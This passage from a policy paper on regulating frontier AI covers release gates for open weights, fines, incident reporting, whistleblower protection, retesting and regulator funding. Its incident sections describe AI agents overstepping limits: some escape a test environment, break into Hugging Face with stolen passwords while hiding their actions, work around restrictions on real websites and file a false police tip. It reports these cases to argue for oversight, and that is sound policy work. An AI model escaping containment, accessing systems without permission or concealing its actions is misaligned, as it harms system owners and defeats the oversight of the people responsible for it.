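None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. There is no register of who has them, and people may have copied the file many times. If 100,000 people have a copy and 99.9 per cent of them obey an order to delete it, 100 people still have a working model, and they are likely to include those who want to do harm. Compliance with car recalls is far lower, as owners of a quarter or more of recalled cars never have them repaired, even though the repair is free and protects their own families.

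An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights would be free to keep using them. A law could make possessing the weights an offence, but it would be very hard to enforce, especially abroad.

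An order after release is still worth issuing, although it falls short of a recall. It can stop large cloud companies from offering the model and remove the weights from the main download sites, which would keep the model from some unskilled users.

The regulator therefore has to do most of its work before publication. If a model scores at or near the set level on the screening test, the law should require the following:

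- **Hostile fine-tuning.** Evaluators remove the refusals and train the model to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks, because some users will do the same. OpenAI used this method on its gpt-oss models, with biology and hacking tasks, before it published them in August 2025.
- **A margin for later progress.** People may use the same weights for years with better tools and more computation. A model that only just passes today may not pass next year.
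- **A comparison with what is already public.** If equally capable open models exist, one more adds little danger, and refusing it would achieve little.
- **A hosted period first.** The developer offers the model on its own servers for, say, 60 days before publishing the weights. If users discover a dangerous ability in that time, the developer can still withdraw the model.
- **Written approval.** Silence from the regulator should never count as permission to do something irreversible.

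These rules may keep the weights of some models private indefinitely, which would deprive researchers of access to them. Giving vetted researchers supervised access would make up for part of that loss. A national law also can't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing its own weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Foreign releases limit what a domestic rule can achieve, but they don't make a dangerous domestic release any safer.

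Stolen weights cause the same problem. A developer that isn't ready to publish a model must also be able to protect it from theft, so the regulator should be able to stop further training for poor security alone.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company only if its expected cost is more than the company expects to gain by breaking the law. If the gain is *G* and the chance of being caught and fined is *p*, the fine must be larger than *G* / *p*.

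A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $40 billion a year and can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model a month early without the required tests. The table shows the largest fine it could face under each law or bill for a 30-day breach, and the average cost if it has a one-in-four chance of paying that fine.

| Law or bill | Fine | Share of the month's sales | Average cost at a 25 per cent chance |
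|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.2% | $250,000 |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.6% | $750,000 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, at the daily minimum | $30 million | 6% | $7.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $30 million | 6% | $7.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $300 million | 60% | $75 million |
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | $1.2 billion | 240% | $300 million |

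California's maximum fine is 0.0025 per cent of this developer's turnover. The early release would earn that much in about an hour and a half, so the fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be fined. A prosecutor could allege several violations, but would need 500 to cancel out the gain.

The EU's maximum fine, $1.2 billion here, is a much better deterrent, but it outweighs a $500 million gain only if the chance of being caught is above about 42 per cent (500 / 1,200). If the chance were one in four, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, or 5 per cent of turnover. If half the extra sales went on costs, the gain would be $250 million and a chance of about 21 per cent would be enough.

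This calculation leaves out other things developers care about, such as lawsuits, customers' trust and the opinion of their own staff. It also assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum, which regulators seldom do. And a 25 per cent chance is too low for some breaches, because everyone would know if a developer ignored an order to withdraw a public model.

The table supports setting the maximum fine as a share of turnover, with an alternative for very profitable breaches. For example, a statute could set the maximum at the highest of 3 per cent of turnover, €15 million or three times the gain from the breach. US criminal law already lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain from the crime. Daily penalties are also useful for continuing breaches, because they give the developer a reason to stop.

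Raising the chance of detection works as well as raising the fine. In the example, unannounced tests that doubled the chance to 50 per cent would deter the developer as much as doubling the fine. Better detection also does less damage than enormous fines when the regulator gets a case wrong. The regulator should reduce the fine for a developer that promptly reports its own breach, since large penalties would otherwise encourage developers to hide breaches.

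Even a large fine falls mainly on shareholders, and a manager who knowingly gave the regulator false results may have left the company before it pays. The law should therefore also make individuals criminally liable, but only for deceiving the regulator or defying its orders. If it also punished honest mistakes about what a model can do, talented people might refuse to do safety work.

### The cost of delay

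Developers are right that a release gate will slow useful products as well as dangerous ones. In the example, a 30-day delay would cost the developer $500 million in sales. The delay would also harm the public, particularly when the model could find security flaws before attackers do.

Short deadlines limit how long the regulator can delay a release, but legislators must decide what happens when it misses one. The developer of an ordinary covered model should then be free to release it. Automatic clearance would be dangerous for a model that needs approval, because an overworked regulator would approve models it had not examined. The developer should instead be able to ask a tribunal to set a final date for the decision and order the regulator to explain the delay.

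The regulator can also allow limited use during a delay. If the concern is hacking, the developer could give the model to hospitals, banks and software companies that want to fix security flaws in their own systems. That head start over attackers might be worth more than an immediate public release.

A delay also does less commercial harm to a developer if its competitors face the same rule. Ayobami points out that Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without adequate ones. Anthropic had a commercial reason for this exception, and a legal duty that covered every developer would have removed much of that reason.

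### Mistakes by the regulator

The regulator will sometimes block a safe model. It may misread a test or rely on an expert who is wrong. The best protection is a quick hearing before someone who did not make the decision. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof at the hearing on the Secretary, which is fair for an emergency order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would hear the case.

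The bill also prevents courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales, or $750 million in the example, before a judge considered the evidence. The sponsors may fear that a court would lift an urgent order before officials had finished their work. A statute can meet that concern without excluding the courts:

> The regulator may order a developer to stop training, using or supplying a model for up to 14 days if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the model creates a serious and urgent risk of severe harm. A judge must review the order within seven days. The order stays in force during the review unless the judge suspends it.

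This lets the regulator act on incomplete evidence, but only for a short time. The judge could hear secret evidence in private and appoint an independent technical adviser.

Some developers may want compensation for orders that turn out to be wrong. Full compensation would make the regulator afraid to act, since one mistake could cost more than its annual budget. Under a better rule, developers would recover their legal costs when they win a challenge to an order, and their losses only if officials acted in bad faith.

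Regulators also approve things they should have stopped, so approval should not protect a developer from later orders or lawsuits. The regulator should publish a review whenever a model it has cleared causes serious harm.

### Political misuse

A government that can stop a model could use that power to punish a company that criticises the government, or to help a rival that supports it. It could also object to a model's answers on political questions and call them a safety problem.

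Drug regulation provides a clear example of political interference. In 2011, the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the Food and Drug Administration, whose scientists wanted to let people of all ages buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. More than a year later, in 2013, a federal judge overturned her decision, finding that it had been politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

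The FRONTIER Act would allow something similar. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary but could issue an order against that official's advice. But the bill contains some good safeguards. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish every final order, redacted where necessary. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The last rule is valuable, but a hostile official could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as a problem with a government contract.

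A stronger design would let only an independent regulator issue orders, and would require ministers to publish any request they make to the regulator, which must be in writing. The statute should also prohibit orders based on political or religious opinions expressed in a model's output. If the regulator treats two similar models differently, it should have to explain why.

A government may also protect a favoured company by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must report an imminent danger, but the Secretary "may" issue an order and has no deadline for deciding. A law should require the government to decide in writing within 72 hours of such a report, give reasons if it decides not to act, and send a copy to the legislature. Officials would then find it harder to claim that nobody had warned them.

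## Reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and testing again

A regulator can restrict a dangerous model only if it learns of the danger. The evaluation before release becomes a poorer guide as time passes, for several reasons:

- **New tools.** A developer may give a model a web browser, a customer's passwords or permission to work for days without supervision. Tests that left these out don't show what the model can now do.
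- **Updates.** Further training can add abilities or weaken refusals, and a developer can change a filter without touching the model.
- **New users.** A bank may start to rely on a model that evaluators tested mainly as a coding assistant.
- **New attacks.** Someone may find a way around a safeguard that nobody tried during the evaluation. The model is the same as before, but the safeguard no longer works.

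A law can deal with this by requiring incident reports, protecting employees who reveal what their company has withheld, and making developers retest their models.

### What counts as an incident

The table compares the Code of Practice published by the European Commission with three US state laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315.

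| Rules | Incidents covered | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | (1) Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; (2) a serious cybersecurity breach; (3) a death; (4) serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | (1) 2 days; (2) 5 days; (3) 10 days; (4) 15 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
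| SB 53 | (1) Tampering with or theft of weights that causes death or injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk; (3) loss of control that causes death or injury; (4) a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
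| SB 315 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

All three state laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's shorter deadline was a late change. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day limit, but legislators negotiated it down to 72 hours and added the "reasonable belief" test, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The test matters because a company can spend weeks deciding whether an incident has definitely happened.

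The state definitions mostly cover only events that have already hurt somebody. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would probably not have to report the theft, although a warning would be most useful then. The state laws also let developers amend a first report but don't require them to. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

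Under the Code, a developer could still argue that a cybersecurity breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms the AI Act lists, such as serious damage to property. This is because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these rules. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, then used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face's servers (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

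Hugging Face's analysis dated the hacking to 9–13 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, one agent entered the company's system about two and a half days before launching the attack, which involved over 17,600 actions. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were built on two of its models, one of them unreleased (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

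OpenAI must have known of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest. The table uses that date to work out the last possible day for a first report:

| Rules | Does the break-in qualify? | In force in July 2026? | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, for developers that had signed it, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | 26 July |
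| SB 53 | No, according to California | Yes | 5 August |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, since the definition is the same | No | 24 July |
| SB 315 | Probably not, for the same reason | No | 24 July |

It is unclear whether California's SB 53 covers this incident. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, and the agents tried to hide what they were doing. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The state could still argue that the agents were hiding from Hugging Face more than from OpenAI, or that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Drafters should write the law so that such an obvious case of an escaped AI agent does not depend on these arguments.

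Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped get the AI Act passed, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code, because by 21 July it would have missed the five-day deadline only if it had known before 16 July that its agents were responsible.

None of these rules requires a developer to tell the victim. Hugging Face had to detect the attack itself, and its customers had to wait for two companies to publish their accounts of it.

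Hugging Face's account was an in-depth report, while OpenAI's was seven bullet points (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). In early August, 15 state attorneys general sent the company a letter telling it to preserve everything related to the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The Code would have made that letter less necessary, because it requires developers that sign it to keep incident records for at least five years.

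Other incidents became public only later. Mission Local describes how models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and an OpenAI incident in May that the public learned about from Reuters. In September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the UK's AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Britain has no frontier AI statute, so no AI law there required such incidents to be reported.

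### Incidents that nobody notices

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

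In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

The false tip probably falls outside all four sets of rules, since it caused no serious harm and involved no break-in. Even if a law had covered it, a deadline that starts on discovery would not have helped much. If a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three reduces the total delay from 75 days to 63. Noticing the incident within five days would reduce the total delay to 20, even with a 15-day deadline.

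A law that requires developers to report incidents must therefore also require them to monitor for incidents. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins, along with stronger cybersecurity (Fortune (2026)). Under the Code, developers already agree to look for incidents in sources such as user feedback, police and media reports, and research papers. These sources are useful for public models but would miss most of what happens inside a company.

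A statute could combine the two duties:

> A developer must report any event during the training, evaluation, internal use or public use of a covered model in which the model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, escapes its test environment, or contributes to death, serious injury or serious damage to property. It must also report any theft of the model's weights. The developer must report within 72 hours of when it knew of the event, or would have known with reasonable monitoring. It must also tell anyone whose systems or safety the event affected.

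This wording covers the Hugging Face break-in but not an attack on a practice network, because the network's owner has agreed to the attack. The developer could report smaller events, such as the police tip, in a monthly summary, but should still tell the people affected immediately.

The first report, due within 72 hours, should be short, because engineers will be busy containing an attack and early reports are often wrong. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use. European companies have had the same 72 hours to report breaches of personal data since 2018.

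### Lessons from drugs and aviation

American drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Most side effects still go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent.

Incident reports are least effective at revealing a harm that is already common from other causes. The painkiller Vioxx was sold from 1999 until 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a clinical trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Similarly, a company that suffers an AI-assisted hack may see nothing unusual about it. In 2007, Congress told the Food and Drug Administration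 to actively search for drug risks, and the agency built a system that analyses insurance claims and health records. An AI regulator should also search for harms itself rather than rely on reports alone.

Aviation has done more to protect people who report incidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

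The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports a violation within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The scheme now gets around 100,000 reports a year. Because the reports are voluntary, they can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

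An AI law could let developers' staff report near misses, such as an escape that a second barrier stopped, to a body that has no power to fine anyone. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the Code, developers provide data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, so a developer with ten near misses and no serious incident files no incident report. The developer may have to update its risk assessment after a near miss, but other companies may never hear about it.

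Anonymity will be harder to protect than in aviation. NASA can conceal which of thousands of pilots filed a report, but a description of an unreleased model may identify its developer, and perhaps the team. So the law should also restrict how officials use these reports. A developer that promptly reports an honest mistake shouldn't be fined based on the report alone, but it should have no protection if it deceived an evaluator or ignored an earlier warning.

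### Whether reports would flood the regulator

A broad definition of an incident could overwhelm a small regulator with trivial reports. *Trust but Verify* identifies triage as one of the main decisions California faces, but also says the state needs to hear enough about serious incidents.

The number of staff needed to handle reports depends on how much time officials spend on each one. Suppose 15 developers each report two serious incidents and 100 near misses a month, for a total of 360 serious incidents and 18,000 near misses a year. If officials spend five days on each serious incident and 10 minutes on each near miss, the work takes about ten full-time staff. If they instead spend half a day on each near miss, it takes about 49.

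Ten people would still be a large share of the AI Office's 36 evaluation staff. A standard form that software can sort would save time. Letting developers group similar events, as the Code already allows for serious incidents, would also help. Officials could read all the serious reports and a random sample of the near misses.

The current state laws are more likely to produce too few reports than too many, because they define incidents so narrowly. The first widely known attack by escaped AI agents did not meet California's definition, so the state may receive very few reports. Narrowing a broad definition after a year of experience would be easier than discovering incidents that nobody had to report.

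### Protecting people who speak up

Incident reporting relies on companies to describe their own failures. An employee may know about an incident that the company left out of its report, or a bad test result that managers ignored.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee needs reasonable cause and can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to address the problem. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it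 to make a report.

The main weakness is that the definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers by chance that a colleague deleted test results may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law.

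Illinois uses the same definition and adds the emergency management agency to the list of recipients, but it leaves out California's rule on the burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law partly makes up for this. That law is better in one way, because it also protects former employees and contractors.

In the EU, the AI Office runs a secure, confidential tool for people who work with AI developers to report suspected violations, and has separate complaint channels for the public and for businesses that build on the models, as Gao describes. EU whistleblower law has also covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a channel with reply deadlines, anonymous communication, and clear rules on trade secrets and on going public. Confidentiality is especially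 important because many of the people with relevant knowledge work in California, where EU employment protections are unlikely to help them.

The OpenAI and Anthropic employees who testified to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October had already left their jobs, but people who leave can still have a lot to lose. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms and released former employees from them. A law that deals only with dismissal would not cover threats to people's shares, which can silence them as effectively as threats to their jobs.

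A stronger clause might read:

> No developer may penalise a current or former employee, contractor or evaluator for giving the regulator information that they reasonably believe shows a serious danger or a breach of this Act. Any contract term, including one about shares or other pay, is void if it would prevent or punish such a report.

Companies worry that employees will use such protection to leak trade secrets or pursue personal grievances. The clause limits both risks because it covers only reports that are based on a reasonable belief and made to a regulator that must keep them confidential. The law should also protect employees who go to a newspaper, but only if the regulator has done nothing for, say, three months or the danger is immediate.

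### Testing again

The Code requires a developer to update its risk assessment when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds. The Code's examples include new tools, further training, new uses, serious incidents, near misses and better evaluation methods. If the reason is a change the developer is making, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish within a "reasonable amount of time".

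Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed. The exception is too generous, because attackers can improve even if the model stays the same. Developers must still act if they have grounds to think their old assessment was wrong, but they may not have any until they test again.

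On the other hand, a full evaluation after every update is impossible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a developer that updates its model every two weeks would release two more versions before it finished testing the first. A law should match the test to the change:

| Event | What to test | When |
|---|---|---|
| A correction that doesn't affect abilities or safeguards | A short automated check | Before release |
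| A new tool or permission | The dangerous abilities that it could increase, with the tool switched on | Before customers get it |
| A replaced or weakened safeguard | The safeguard, against current attacks | Before the change takes effect |
| Other material changes, such as extensive further training | Everything in the original evaluation that the change could affect | Before release |
| A serious incident or near miss | Whether the event can happen again, and whether similar models share the fault | Starting within seven days |
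| Six months without a full evaluation | Safeguards against new attacks, and a sample of the capability tests with better tools | By the end of the sixth month |

A small test can't show that a safeguard is highly reliable. If 30 independent attempts to get around a safeguard all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a success. Thirty attempts may be enough after a minor change to a filter, but not if the safeguard is the main justification for releasing a model with dangerous biological capabilities.

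Monitoring helps evaluators decide what to test. The Code's examples of monitoring include rewards for people who find flaws, privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Developers also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

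A developer can't see how people use an open-weight model on their own computers, so it has to rely more on public evidence and repeated tests. The tests should cover the most dangerous modified versions that others have published. If one of these versions is good at attacking hospital systems, the regulator can warn hospitals and help them fix the weaknesses it exploits.

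## Staffing, funding and independence of the regulator

A regulator needs staff to run tests, defend its orders in court and read incident reports. It also needs money that neither ministers nor developers can easily take away. The public bodies that now oversee frontier AI vary widely in size, and some of the best funded have no legal powers.

### What the existing bodies have

Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Three days after Stan's article, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. This may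 be largely the same team that Stan described.

The AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and wanted another 35 by the end of that year. In November, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more. Months later, Virkkunen put the number of staff at just over 140.

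*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article from AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030. It predicts that until then, enforcement will mostly be in response to complaints. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued before the rules took effect that the Office needed more than 200 people to implement them.

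Britain's AISI has more money, with annual funding of £80 million. In a December speech covered in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, contrasted this with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year. The comparison is a poor guide to how much testing costs, since much of that spending goes on data centres and chips.

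In October, the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual funding by half.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with developers, started with much less funding. In 2024, Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million.

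The American states mostly send incident reports to agencies whose main work is something else. California's go to an emergency office that deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Illinois's go to an emergency agency that also handles floods and tornadoes, though it has technical experience from regulating radioactive materials. New York has put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which recovers its operating costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. This gives it a model for charging developers.

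Established safety regulators are larger:

| Body | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, of whom 36 to just over 40 work on AI safety (2026) | No annual figure; €46.5 million in initial funding |
| AISI | About 250, of whom about 90 were technical (August 2025) | £80 million (2026) |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | About 700 | A little over £100 million |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | About $944 million (2024) |
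| US Food and Drug Administration | More than 18,000 | About $7.2 billion (2024) |

The FDA also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco, so its total is a poor target for an AI regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is a better comparison because it oversees a few large companies. It has about 20 staff for each of its 35 or so nuclear sites. The AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, about one for each member of the evaluation unit. A nuclear site needs more physical inspection than an AI laboratory, but it changes much less from year to year.

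### How many people a regulator needs

A drafter can estimate the number of evaluators from the number of models. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose a full evaluation takes eight people six weeks, or 48 person-weeks, and a material update takes four people three weeks, or 12 person-weeks. With 12 full evaluations and 24 updates a year, the work is:

> 12 × 48 + 24 × 12 = 864 person-weeks

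At 44 working weeks a year, this takes about 20 full-time evaluators. The total changes with the number of models and with how much of the work software can do:

| Assumption | Person-weeks | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 864 | 20 |
| Twice as many models and updates | 1,728 | 39 |
| Automation removes 30 per cent of the work | 605 | 14 |
| Automation removes half the work | 432 | 10 |
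| Twice as many models, 30 per cent less work on each | 1,210 | 27 |
| Twice as many models, half the work on each | 864 | 20 |

Automation will help most with running tests and scoring answers. If those tasks take 40 per cent of evaluators' time and software removes three-quarters of that, their total workload falls by only 30 per cent. People still have to decide what to test, investigate odd results and defend their conclusions. The regulator also can't safely let a model grade itself, and AI agents made frequent errors when METR used them to analyse the Hugging Face break-in. A finance ministry shouldn't assume that automation will offset the extra work created by a growing number of models.

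The regulator also needs enough evaluators for its busiest weeks, because developers often release models close together to keep up with each other. If four models arrive at once, each requiring 48 evaluator-weeks of work, and the regulator has about six weeks to finish, it needs 32 evaluators (4 × 48 / 6), even though 20 would be enough over the year. It could borrow accredited private evaluators for the peak, or the law could let it extend the deadline when several applications arrive in the same fortnight. Without either option, the regulator would probably do shorter tests.

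Evaluators are only part of the staff. A plausible regulator might also need:

- ten people to handle incident reports;
- eight lawyers;
- six investigators;
- six people to run secure computers;
- five to write standards and revise thresholds;
- five for management, recruitment and public reporting.

That makes 60 people, who would cost £9 million a year at £150,000 each, including pensions and offices. Computing, outside experts and buildings might bring the total to around £20 million, a quarter of AISI's present funding. Britain could therefore afford a testing regulator fairly easily, but hiring the evaluators would be harder. The AI Office has 36 evaluation staff, so it could supply the 20 evaluators in the starting case, but it would have only 16 people left for everything else.

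### Three ways to pay

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The regulator owes nothing to developers | Ministers can cut the budget after an unwelcome decision |
| A fee for each application | Income rises with the number of models to review | Income stops if applications stop, and nobody pays for monitoring old models |
| An annual levy on all covered developers | Predictable income that can pay for any of the regulator's work | A few large companies may expect influence in return |

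A levy on developers' turnover is the best main source of funding for a frontier regulator, because the number of applications will vary widely from year to year and a dangerous model can need attention long after its review. The levy can also be small. If covered developers had a combined turnover of $200 billion and the regulator cost $30 million, the rate would be 0.015 per cent, and a developer with a turnover of $40 billion would pay $6 million.

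Taxpayers should still cover part of the cost, particularly for research to improve the tests, since its benefits go well beyond the regulated companies. The same budget could pay for the free screening tests for small developers.

A levy is a better way to raise money from industry than gifts. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), and Hürriyet Daily News reported that the government is investing £100 million in it. The laboratory isn't a regulator and may do useful work with that help, but a regulator funded the same way could lose up to two-thirds of its resources by annoying two companies. The law should bar the regulator from taking voluntary money, free computing or seconded staff from developers.

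The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues there is a strong case for exploring industry contributions to testing and monitoring, and calls such contributions standard practice in many other regulated sectors. Two of those sectors, drugs and nuclear power, have decades of experience to learn from.

### What drug user fees changed

By the early 1990s, the FDA had too few reviewers, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. It now aims to either approve or refuse most standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and most priority applications within six.

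The US Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the number of reviewers explained this improvement better than the source of their funding, so Congress might have achieved much the same result by paying for the extra reviewers with tax money.

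The FDA now depends heavily on these payments. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, and an annual fee of about $400,000 for each approved product. Fees supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on regulating human drugs. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would have to lay off many reviewers, so it is in a weak position to refuse what companies ask for.

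Congress included one safeguard that an AI law should copy. The FDA can collect industry fees only if tax funding stays above a minimum level, so legislators can't replace public money with industry money. The fees paid for getting drugs onto the market sooner, but for the first ten years the FDA could not spend them on monitoring approved drugs to find out which should be withdrawn.

#### Approvals just before the deadline

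Deadlines may have made some decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before deadlines once the fee law took effect. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of gaining a severe safety warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

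An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, about 10 per cent of the drugs approved near the deadline would be withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the researchers had some dates wrong and that the agency's own data showed no statistically significant link. The researchers corrected their data and maintained that a link remained. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published another study linking approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems. These findings don't prove that haste was the cause, because hard cases take longer and the drugs approved just before the deadline may be riskier to begin with.

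Other evidence is more favourable to the fees. The Government Accountability Office found that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their deliberately high estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years of life lost. Even if deadlines caused some bad approvals, the system as a whole could still have done more good than harm.

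That calculation may not carry over to AI. A harmful drug injures the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, while a model that helped someone start an epidemic could cause more harm than many years of faster releases prevented. An AI regulator should still have deadlines, because developers need to plan. It should also publish the share of its decisions made in the last three days before a deadline, and check whether models cleared in those days cause more incidents. Managers should not earn bonuses for the number of models they clear. If a reviewer asks in writing for more time because of an unresolved danger, a senior official should have to give written reasons for any refusal.

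### Cost recovery in nuclear regulation

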